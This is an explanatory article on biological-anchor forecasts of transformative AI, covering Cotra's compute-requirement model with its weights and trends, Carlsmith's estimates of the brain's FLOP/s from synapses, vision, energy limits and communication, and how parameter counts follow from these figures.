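# Brain-size estimates, compute spending and AI timelines: how uncertain the inputs are and how much that matters

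## How does an estimate of brain size become a date for advanced AI?

Biological anchors are quantities from biology, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, that forecasters use to guess how much computation it would take to create advanced AI. A forecaster can then estimate what that computation would cost and extend the trends in prices and budgets to find the year in which some developer could afford it. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. It gave even odds of advanced AI by around 2050. Cotra called the report's estimates "very much in flux" in the post that announced it, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020).

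Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Cotra said that the world economy doubles about every 25 years and that transformative AI would make it double every two and a half. That definition doesn't specify the kind of software, so for the calculation she narrowed it to a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it.

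Open Philanthropy cared most about the early part of the forecast. If there was a believable case for at least a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036, it would spend more on AI and direct the money to existing institutions and methods. Cotra said that if advanced AI was unlikely within 30 years, slower investments such as work with high-school students would start to look better.

### The units

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.2. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 explainer, gives the example of a Japanese supercomputer that runs at about 1e17 FLOP/s, where 1e17 means a 1 followed by 17 zeros. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain, which she took from her colleague Joe Carlsmith, was 1e15 FLOP/s. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the supercomputer is two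 orders of magnitude faster than that estimate.

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, is a very long chain of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain. A formula that predicts the price of a house as *a* times the floor area plus *b* has two parameters, *a* and *b*. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion.

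The developer sets those numbers by training the network, which means running it on many examples and adjusting the parameters after each batch to improve the results. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. AlphaStar, a system from the laboratory DeepMind that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, which the Japanese supercomputer could perform in twelve days at full speed.

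### From running a brain to training one

Forecasters were comparing hardware with the brain long before 2020. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed, then extrapolated the falling price of computation to find the year when a machine that fast would cost little, say $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra told Filan that such forecasts tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030, which she thought was too soon.

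Her reason was that a machine fast enough to run a brain is useless without the program. She assumed that a transformative model would need about 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, because engineered systems mostly perform worse than their natural counterparts. The Japanese supercomputer was already ten times faster than that, so if speed were enough, somebody would have built a transformative model by 2020.

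What the older method left out was the cost of finding the program, and in machine learning that cost dwarfs the cost of running it. Astral Codex Ten makes the point with GPT-3: on the sort of computer that runs the model, training it would take tens or hundreds of years. For a network of roughly brain size, Cotra estimated the bill as a product:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

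A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much as a person does in one second. The middle term, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. The feedback is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but may take ten minutes for one judged by the final result of a StarCraft game. A larger model needs more compute to process each data point, and the number of data points also grows with the parameter count, so a tenfold increase in model size raises training compute by about two orders of magnitude.

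Estimating the cost of the search also gave people a reason to expect AI on intermediate dates, which they had mostly overlooked. By Cotra's account, opinion before the report fell into two camps. One expected AI any day because brain-sized computers were nearly affordable, and the other put it 70 years off because current methods would never get there. Training would cost many orders of magnitude more than running one brain, but that cost is finite and falling, so the decades in between look likely too.

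### The compute requirement

Cotra's model has two parts. The first estimates the compute requirement, which is the amount of training compute that would suffice for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. There is no single biological figure for this because it is unclear what should count as "training" a brain, which could be a single childhood or all of evolution. Cotra used six anchors, gave each a probability distribution over the requirement, and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be right.

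| Anchor | What it assumes | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles what one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 5% | 1e28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Roughly brain-sized model, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% | 1e31 |
| Genome | Same speed, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 3e33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Roughly brain-sized model, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3e34 |
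| Neural network, long horizon | Roughly brain-sized model, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 15% | 1e38 |
| Evolution | Training resembles what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10% | 1e41 |
| None of these | The requirement is larger than any anchor implies | 10% | not estimated |

These weights and medians come from Cotra's own text, and widely read summaries differ. A 2022 summary by the research organisation Epoch AI gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and a median of 1e32, and the long horizon a weight of 20% and a median of 1e37. Astral Codex Ten has the weights right but puts the three network anchors at 1e30, 1e33 and 1e36. It also puts the lifetime anchor at 1e24, which is the raw biological figure before Cotra multiplied it by about a thousand, reasoning that machines learn less efficiently than children.

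The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and the full distribution spans about 22. Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and that nearly all the criticism she received was about them. Some readers thought the lifetime anchor's compute would be enough, while others thought nothing less than the evolution anchor's would be. She had tried giving all the anchors equal weight, and the median date and the chance of AI within 30 years barely changed. The chances within five and ten years changed a good deal, and the forecast's sponsor cared most about the near term.

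Before combining the anchors, Cotra also trimmed the low end of every distribution. She reasoned that if the compute used to train AlphaStar, which cost about $1 million, were enough for transformative AI, some company would have built it already. She therefore set the probability of a requirement below 1e23 FLOP to zero and reduced the probabilities between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher values. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor and 10% in the short-horizon one. People who expected transformative AI within about five years objected that this ruled out their view in advance, and Cotra conceded that it did to some extent. Phasing out the reduction gradually seems fair, because the argument is strong at $1 million but weak at $10 billion, roughly what 1e27 FLOP would have cost in 2020.

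### Where the two sides meet

The other side of the model is how much compute a developer can afford, which depends on three trends. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result, and Cotra assumed that this requirement halves every two to three years. Price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, rises as hardware improves, and she assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Willingness to spend is the most a developer will pay for a single training run's compute. She put it at $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.

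A simplified calculation shows how these produce a date. The medium-horizon median is 3e34 FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP, so the training run would have cost $300,000 trillion, far more than all the wealth in the world. The calculation assumes that the price of computation and the requirement each halve every 2.5 years from 2020, and that the United States economy grows 3% a year from about $21 trillion.

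| Year | Largest budget for one run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP the budget buys | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4e17 | 4e26 | 7.5e33 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4e18 | 2e29 | 4.7e32 |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 1e20 | 4.5e31 | 2.9e31 |

In 2025 the developer's budget is too small by a factor of nearly 20 million. By 2035 the factor has fallen to about 2,300, and by 2045 the budget is large enough. The gap shrinks by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year while spending is still doubling, and more slowly once spending reaches the 1% ceiling, which in this example happens in the early 2040s.

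Cotra's model does the same sum for whole distributions. It helps to combine the three trends into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress since a base year, here 2020. For any year *t*, the probability that transformative AI is affordable is then

P(t) = Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ(Eᵢ(t))

where wᵢ is the weight on anchor *i*, Eᵢ(t) is the effective compute that the largest budget buys in that year, and Fᵢ is the share of that anchor's distribution lying at or below that amount. Effective compute carries the anchor's label because Cotra gave the cheaper anchors less room for algorithmic improvement, thinking them already closer to the best possible. The three trends enter as single best-guess curves that flatten out eventually. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the result therefore comes from the requirement side. The "none of these" category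 adds nothing to the total in any year, since Cotra assumed that a requirement above the evolution anchor would mean no transformative AI this century. She let its weight shrink from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100.

Epoch AI reports the result as a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The curve crosses 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, and Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, rounds differently in his summary for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, giving more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055.

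Cotra also ran the model with inputs she considered conservative and with inputs she considered aggressive, and thought both sets worth publishing. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares the results. Her best guess gave an 18% probability of advanced AI by 2036, while the conservative run gave 2% and the aggressive run 45%. For a funder whose threshold was 10% by that year, these estimates would justify quite different budgets.

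### Affordability and arrival

This procedure estimates the year in which somebody could afford the computation. Cotra used that year as a proxy for when transformative AI arrives, on the view that compute is the scarcest ingredient. Epoch AI offers some support for that view, noting that researchers had proposed many of today's successful algorithms decades before the hardware existed to make them work, and that compute has grown far faster than algorithmic efficiency. Compute is also easy to measure. When Filan asked why she had not just extended the trend in what AI systems can do, Cotra answered that nobody agrees on what to plot. She had heard people argue from the same record of progress that human-level AI was a couple of years away and that it was a thousand years away.

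Cotra thought the model's probabilities for near dates were too high. A developer with the money still needs suitable data and a training environment in which the model can attempt the relevant tasks huge numbers of times. Regulation could interfere, and Karnofsky adds that somebody has to hire the researchers and run the experiments. Filan pointed out that the training run also takes time: a machine doing 1e20 FLOP/s would need about 100,000 days, or nearly 300 years, to perform 1e30 FLOP. Cotra replied that developers can process much of the data in parallel, so the delay is probably modest for the anchors that require less compute, but she was unsure about the evolution and long-horizon anchors.

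She thought the forecasting model's probabilities were too low for dates far in the future. The model covers only one route, a brute-force training run on a single enormous network using refinements of 2020 methods, and researchers would probably find others over fifty years. A collection of specialised systems might transform the economy before any single network could, or programmers might write by hand part of what the network would otherwise have to learn. She later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that she had meant the report as a somewhat conservative argument for readers who doubted that such a transformation was plausible within a couple of decades.

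Together, the two corrections would lower the curve at the start and raise it at the end, which concentrates the forecast around the middle of the century. But Cotra also told Filan that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's, because the model itself might be wrong. These claims seem to conflict, unless she meant a wider spread around the median and a smaller chance of no transformative AI this century. She trusted the median more than the model's other outputs, but it now looks too late. By 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, with most estimates then falling between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

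## How much computation does the human brain perform?

Five of Cotra's six anchors depend on how fast the human brain computes. Her figure of 1e15 FLOP/s comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a companion report from Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists, and tried four ways of estimating the number.

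Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software, which could be very hard to write. He put the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required, a million times as much, at less than 10%. He described his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations on a question where neuroscience has no consensus.

| Method | What it estimates | FLOP/s |
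|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | The cost of modelling the signals between brain cells | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Functional, from the retina | The cost of doing what the retina does, scaled up to the brain | 1e12 to 1e20 |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | The cost of recognising images, scaled up to the brain | 1e13 to 3e17 |
| Limit | The most computation the brain's energy supply could support | Ceilings of 1e19 to 7e21 |
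| Communication | The computation that usually goes with the brain's rate of moving information | 1e14 or less, or 1e16 to 3e17 |

### Enough, required and equivalent

Carlsmith's question covers any cognitive task a human brain can do, such as reading a description of a software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. Only the inputs and outputs matter, so a program can get the same results in a different way from the brain.

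*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter summary, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is steel. By working out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, a builder might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not that 100,000 are required, because a better design might use far fewer.

One working design can show that a given amount of computation is enough for a task, but showing that the task requires that much would mean ruling out every program that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. The amount of computation the brain uses is poor evidence of the minimum, because the brain can be very inefficient. A person who multiplies two large numbers in their head uses a great many neurons, while a computer does it in one FLOP.

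Carlsmith is more than 50% confident that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's task performance, and more than 90% confident that 1e21 is enough. He words the second estimate as a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 is required, which is equivalent. Neither figure is a minimum, and he finds it plausible that less than 1e13 would be enough.

The number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain is harder to define because it depends on what has to match. It could mean the fewest FLOP/s needed by any program that performs the same tasks, by one that performs them in a brain-like way, or by one that engineers could actually find. Carlsmith found no natural way to define "brain-like", since a model might copy neurons with or without the channels in their membranes. What engineers could find matters most for forecasting, but neuroscience provides only indirect evidence about it. Cotra's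 assumption that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's FLOP/s is a rough allowance for the difference between the brain and what engineers could find.

### Counting spikes at synapses

The brain has about 100 billion neurons. A neuron fires an electrical pulse, called a spike, when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. The spike travels along a branching fibre to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it usually raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, and the size of that effect is the synapse's weight.

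The mechanistic method estimates what it would cost to model this activity in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Carlsmith relied on it most. He assumed that a process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, which allows a model to skip most of the cell's chemistry. The core of the estimate is a product:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike

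| Factor | Low | High | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 | 1 order of magnitude |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 1 order of magnitude |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 | 2 orders of magnitude |
| Product | 1e13 | 1e17 | 4 orders of magnitude |

On a logarithmic scale, half of the spread comes from the last factor. The middle of each range on that scale (about 3e14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike at each synapse) gives 1e15 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's best guess for a fairly brain-like model.

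The synapse count follows from anatomists' estimates of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. The firing rate is lower than in many older calculations, which often assumed 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith gave most weight to Peter Lennie's 2003 argument from energy use. Lennie calculated that if neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated that they average 0.16. Direct recordings tend to give higher rates, but they may be biased because electrodes pick up the most active cells. If the true average were 10 spikes a second, the top of the range would rise to 1e18.

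The number of FLOP per spike contributes most to the spread and has the least measurement behind it. The low figure of one FLOP counts only the addition of the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The arithmetic needn't be precise, since experiments suggest that a synapse's strength carries only a few bits of information. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who builds circuits modelled on biology, allowed 40 FLOP for how each synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith rounded this up to 100 to cover anything he had missed.

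The product also implicitly assumes that a synapse requires no computation when no spike arrives, and this assumption matters more than any of the factors. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every step, typically a thousand times a second. At one FLOP per update, this requires 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, three or four orders of magnitude more than counting one FLOP only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith thought that skipping the idle synapses was an engineering problem and that the brain's abilities don't depend on those extra updates. If he was wrong, his whole range is too low.

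A model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may have to do this calculation at every time step, so the total computation is similar to that for synapses. The simple units in artificial neural networks would need about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. A compact model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many known firing patterns, needs about 10,000. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, needs about a million. For 1e11 neurons, these come to 1e13, 1e15 and 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin–Huxley model was more detailed than necessary, and expected many computational neuroscientists to agree.

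### Scaling up from vision

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computation required to cover the whole brain. Hans Moravec used the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million of its neurons, called ganglion cells, send its output along the optic nerve. Moravec assumed that each one signals edges and movement in its patch of the scene ten times a second. Based on his experience with robot vision, he estimated that a computer would need 100 calculations to produce each signal, or 1e9 calculations a second for the whole retina.

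The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and up to a million times as many synapses. Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina by these ratios gives 1e12 to 1e15 calculations a second for the brain. But the retina does more than he allowed for. It adapts to changes in light, anticipates movement, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes of individual ganglion cells. Carlsmith estimated that two of these networks use 1e7 and 1e8 FLOP/s per cell, compared with the 1,000 calculations per second that Moravec allowed. Scaling up these figures in the same way gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith took this as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is too low, because the networks weren't designed to be as small as possible and predicting every spike may be harder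 than doing the retina's job. He was also unsure how the computation needed would grow from a few cells to a million.

Carlsmith compared the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, with an image classifier called EfficientNet-B2. The classifier needs 1e9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 1e10 FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, he multiplied this figure by 100 because people recognise objects more reliably in unfamiliar settings, then assumed that the improved classifier would do 1% of the visual cortex's work. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the classifier would represent 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, which gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

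Those percentages are very uncertain. For his high estimate, Carlsmith multiplied by 1,000 and admitted that he "basically just pulled this number out of thin air". It's also unclear whether a classifier does any definite share of the visual cortex's work. Neurons there respond to an animal's own movements as well as to what it sees, and Carlsmith compared the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He gave the functional method less weight than the mechanistic one for these reasons, and because the retina is more specialised than the rest of the brain and probably changes less with experience. Still, only rather extreme assumptions about the classifier push the visual-cortex estimate far above 1e17, which he took as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low.

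### The energy limit

The limit method asks how much computation the brain could do on its energy supply. It uses a result by the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed that erasing information has a minimum cost. Erasing a bit merges two possible states of a machine into one, which lowers the machine's entropy. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to take up at least as much as the machine loses, in the form of heat. The minimum heat per bit is

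E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on at most about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase no more than about 7e21 bits a second.

An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and outputs one, so an operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits. A perfectly energy-efficient computer running on the brain's power supply could therefore do about 1e21 such operations a second. Current digital multipliers erase around 500 bits per 8-bit multiplication because of their intermediate steps, which would lower the figure to 1e19.

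These limits would be firm if the brain worked by performing ordinary FLOPs, but nobody knows whether it does. Some hard computations don't need to erase any information. For example, factoring the product of two primes can take an enormous number of FLOP, but each product has only one pair of prime factors, so no information has to be erased. In theory, a machine can do almost any computation with very little erasure. A brain that worked this way could stay within Landauer's limit and still do something that would take more than 7e21 FLOP/s to reproduce.

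Most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought this very unlikely, because brain tissue is so wasteful by this standard. A single spike in the cortex releases 10 to 100 billion times kT. A molecule of ATP, which cells use for energy, releases about 25 kT, and the brain uses at most about 2e20 of these molecules a second. If every useful operation uses at least one ATP molecule, and one FLOP is enough to reproduce it, the brain needs no more than about 1e20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found this kind of argument stronger than the one from erasure, so his confidence that 1e21 FLOP/s is enough depends more on how brain tissue works than on a law of physics.

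### Communication and rival estimates

A computer has to move numbers around as well as combine them, so the brain's computation can be estimated from how fast it moves information. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated that rate. The V100, a computer chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, moves data 10 to 300 times faster than his estimate for the brain, depending on the distance. If the brain compares no better with the chip in computation than in communication, it does no more than the chip's 1e14 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts instead measured the ratio of computation to communication in eight supercomputers and applied it to the brain, which gave 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either calculation in detail and put little weight on them.

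Most other published estimates also multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate. They range from about 1e12 to 1e17 operations a second, mainly because they assume different counts and rates. Their rough agreement with Carlsmith's estimate is weak support for it, since a flaw in the shared method would affect all of them.

Estimates that count smaller parts of the brain are much higher. Paul Thagard, a philosopher, counted proteins instead of neurons and got 1e21 calculations a second. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who were studying how to copy whole brains in software, gave figures from 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of neural populations to 1e43 for one that follows single molecules. Most participants in a workshop on the subject expected the necessary level of detail to require between 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP/s. That is well above Carlsmith's range, though he noted that people who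 attend such a workshop are unlikely to be typical. The highest figures are of limited use to a forecaster because an AI system doesn't have to reproduce the brain's molecules to do its work.

### Why it could take more

The simplest neuron models add up all the inputs at the cell body. In real neurons, most inputs arrive on dendrites, branching fibres that can combine signals locally and produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body. Carlsmith thought dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire.

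The most striking evidence for a high figure comes from David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, who trained neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex. The networks received the spikes arriving at the neuron's synapses and had to predict to the millisecond when it would fire. In the 2020 version of their work, this took a network seven layers deep, but one hidden layer was enough when they removed the effect of NMDA receptors, which is slow and depends on voltage. In the version published in 2021, reprinted in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), they put the depth at five to eight layers and attribute it mainly to how these receptors interact with the shape of the dendrites.

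Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 2e10 FLOP/s. A hundred billion such networks would need 2e21 FLOP/s, two million times his central estimate.

He gave this result limited weight. The researchers thought a much smaller network might work, so their figure is an upper bound on the neuron's complexity. They also predicted individual spikes and voltages very precisely, when the brain may often need only a neuron's average firing rate. And something that takes a lot of computation to predict, such as a hurricane, isn't necessarily a powerful computer. The energy argument also counts against the high figure, since 2e21 FLOP/s is at least ten operations for every ATP molecule the brain uses.

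Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed a direct test: teaching a living neuron a task that a network of this depth can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure, but Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

A single neuron can use its dendrites to solve the XOR problem, which is to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026), which compares neurons with the basic units of quantum computers, cites this result from Aizenbud and colleagues. It counts against the simplest neuron models, because a unit that only adds its inputs and applies a threshold can't solve XOR. But three such units together can, so the difference is a few FLOP rather than billions. The paper also notes that neuroscientists usefully approximate neurons as on-off variables, and its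 own model tracks only the average activity of populations of neurons. Simple models are therefore useful for some purposes, but this doesn't show that they would reproduce everything a brain can do.

Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that dendrites might add little computation because they branch like a tree, so each local calculation can use only the inputs along its own branch. Carlsmith's example is a neuron with 1,000 inputs. Adding them up and applying one non-linear step takes 1,010 FLOP, if the step takes 10. Dividing the inputs among ten dendritic branches, each with its own step, raises the total to only 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total would rise about elevenfold. These comparisons assume that the model processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's main estimate counts computation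 only for spikes, and relative to that lower baseline, recalculating hundreds of branches every millisecond could increase the computation 100 or 1,000 times. The tree structure therefore keeps the increase small only if a model can avoid most of those recalculations.

Learning may also require extra computation, because synapses change with experience and nobody knows what rule they follow. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same as for transmitting the signal. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on each side of it take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The method that trains most artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Slower changes, such as growing new synapses, are probably too rare to matter much. However, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also adjust the ion channels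 in its membranes, which far outnumber synapses. Carlsmith agreed that he couldn't rule out much higher requirements, but he didn't think ignorance about learning was itself a reason to expect them.

The brain's other cells, called glia, may process information as well. In zebrafish, one type seems to keep track of whether the animal's actions are working and changes its behaviour when they aren't. Better counts put the ratio of glia to neurons at about one to one, rather than the ten to one that textbooks long gave. If a glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, including glia would at most about double the total, which is a small change compared with a range of four orders of magnitude. One estimate is that a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that glia process less information than neurons do.

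The estimate could be too low for many reasons, but these tend to be correlated, so having many of them doesn't guarantee that one is right. If synapses evolved to do complicated processing, dendrites probably did too, and if simple models are good enough for one, they are more likely to be good enough for the other.

### Why it could take less

Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to compensate by using many of them to represent the same thing. In recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables seem to describe most of the activity. Digital computers have little noise to overcome, so a program might track those few variables and ignore the individual cells. Carlsmith thought this could make the true figure much smaller, and said he would look into it first if he had more time. However, laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, which may make their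 brain activity look simpler than it is.

Counting parts can also greatly overstate how much computation a machine performs. A V100 GPU has about 2e10 transistors, which can switch about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count each switch as one FLOP and estimate 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the 1e14 it performs. If synapses resemble transistors in this respect, the mechanistic method could overestimate the brain's computation by a similar factor. But a count made at the wrong level of detail could also miss something essential and come out too low.

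Better algorithms could reduce the figure further. The brain evolved with slow, unreliable cells, had to fit in a skull and run on 20 watts, and could never be redesigned from scratch. Engineers face none of these restrictions, so they may find ways to do the same work with less computation. Christiano expected these savings to be limited because he thought that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources.

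It might also be possible to leave out parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum. It contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one reportedly have near-normal intelligence. Carlsmith didn't think this would save much computation, because the cerebellum accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass and less than a tenth of its energy use, and tasks that need fine movement probably depend on it.

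He found the arguments for a lower figure more persuasive than those for a higher one. His sample may have influenced him, since he suspected that the experts willing to talk to him leaned towards low estimates. There is also little direct proof that simple models are enough. Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. A shortage of FLOP/s doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, so the failure is better evidence that neurons are poorly understood than that they perform a lot of computation.

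### Memory and bandwidth

All of these figures assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. Memory and bandwidth are often the bottleneck. Ten V100s can perform 1e15 FLOP/s, but each holds only about 3e10 bytes. If each synapse's strength takes one byte to store, storing all of the brain's synapses would require 3,000 to 30,000 of the chips, which would have to exchange data with one another. An AI system may not need to store that much, depending on how many parameters it takes to match the brain, but a forecast based on FLOP/s alone could leave out this constraint. Storing the synaptic weights in Izhikevich's brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's connections at every time step.

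## How many parameters would a model matched to the brain have?

A "brain-sized" neural network can mean at least three things, and the parameter counts they imply differ by up to a factor of about a million. A network with one parameter per synapse would have between 1e14 and 1e15 parameters. A network that does as much computation per second as the brain would typically have about 3e14, by Cotra's central estimate. A network with one parameter per byte of information in the human genome would have 7.5e8. GPT-3 had 1.75e11 parameters, about 230 times the genome-based count, but the synapse-based count is at least 570 times larger than GPT-3's.

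The parameter count matters to the forecast because larger networks need more training data. Cotra's three neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, use the count based on speed, and the genome anchor uses the number of bytes in the genome. No anchor uses the synapse count directly, though she compared her result with it.

### From speed to size

Cotra started from speed because she considered computation more fundamental than parameter count. FLOP can describe an ordinary program as well as a neural network, while parameters mean different things in different designs. To get from speed to size, she needed to know how much work each parameter does:

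FLOP per parameter per second = FLOP per parameter per forward pass × forward passes per second

A forward pass is one run of an input through the network, such as to produce the next word. In the simplest networks, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per pass, so doubling the parameters doubles the FLOP. Networks that process images use many more FLOP per parameter, but the ratio stays roughly constant as a given design grows. Cotra put typical designs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per pass. The designs above that range are mostly pure image models, which she thought were a poor guide to a transformative model.

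She assumed 0.1 to 10 passes a second. A synapse receives roughly 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which suggests using each parameter about that often. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about four, so a language model that handles about one word per pass would need a few passes a second to keep up. A typical human reaction takes 250 milliseconds and a fighter pilot's takes closer to 100, so matching those would require four to ten passes a second.

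These are rates at human speed, so the seconds are subjective ones. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model that performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would then have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1e15, at 10 FLOP per parameter, and these are the figures in Astral Codex Ten's explainer. Cotra's own central figures are different. She expected researchers to keep parameter counts down in order to save on training data, so she moved the whole distribution for speed down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30:

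parameters = 1e16 ÷ 30 ≈ 3e14

The 1.5 is an exponent. Reading it as 1.5 FLOP per parameter would make the model about 20 times too large.

Cotra noted that 3e14 is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. The match is reassuring but isn't independent evidence, because Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed is itself a synapse count multiplied by a few FLOP per synapse per second. Cotra multiplied that speed by ten and divided it by 30, a net division by three, which gives roughly the synapse count Carlsmith started with.

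### The allowance for worse engineering

Cotra ties parameters to speed, so her tenfold allowance for the inefficiency of engineered systems makes the model ten times larger as well as ten times faster. Astral Codex Ten describes two kinds of evidence for the allowance: comparisons between natural systems and machines that do similar jobs, and comparisons between AI systems and animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation. For example, AlphaStar used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and Cotra judged the two about equally impressive. Astral Codex Ten finds that judgment unclear, since bees don't play StarCraft.

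Comparisons between machines and nature depend on the measure used. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with ten machines. The best machine was 50 times more efficient than the best animal when measured by mass carried times distance per unit of energy, but the best animal was about 200 times more efficient when measured by distance per unit of energy. The second measure doesn't count the mass carried, so it favours very light animals and machines.

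It is hard to say whether a brain is more like an airliner or a butterfly in this respect. *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares how bees and machine-learning models classify images after seeing only a few examples. After several approximations and judgement calls, it finds that the models match bees with 1,000 times less computation. Applied to the whole human brain, that ratio would cut the model's speed from 1e16 to 1e12 FLOP/s and its size to about 3e10 parameters, which is smaller than GPT-3. That's a lot to conclude from one task, especially one that computers are good at, but it shows that Cotra's allowance could be in the wrong direction.

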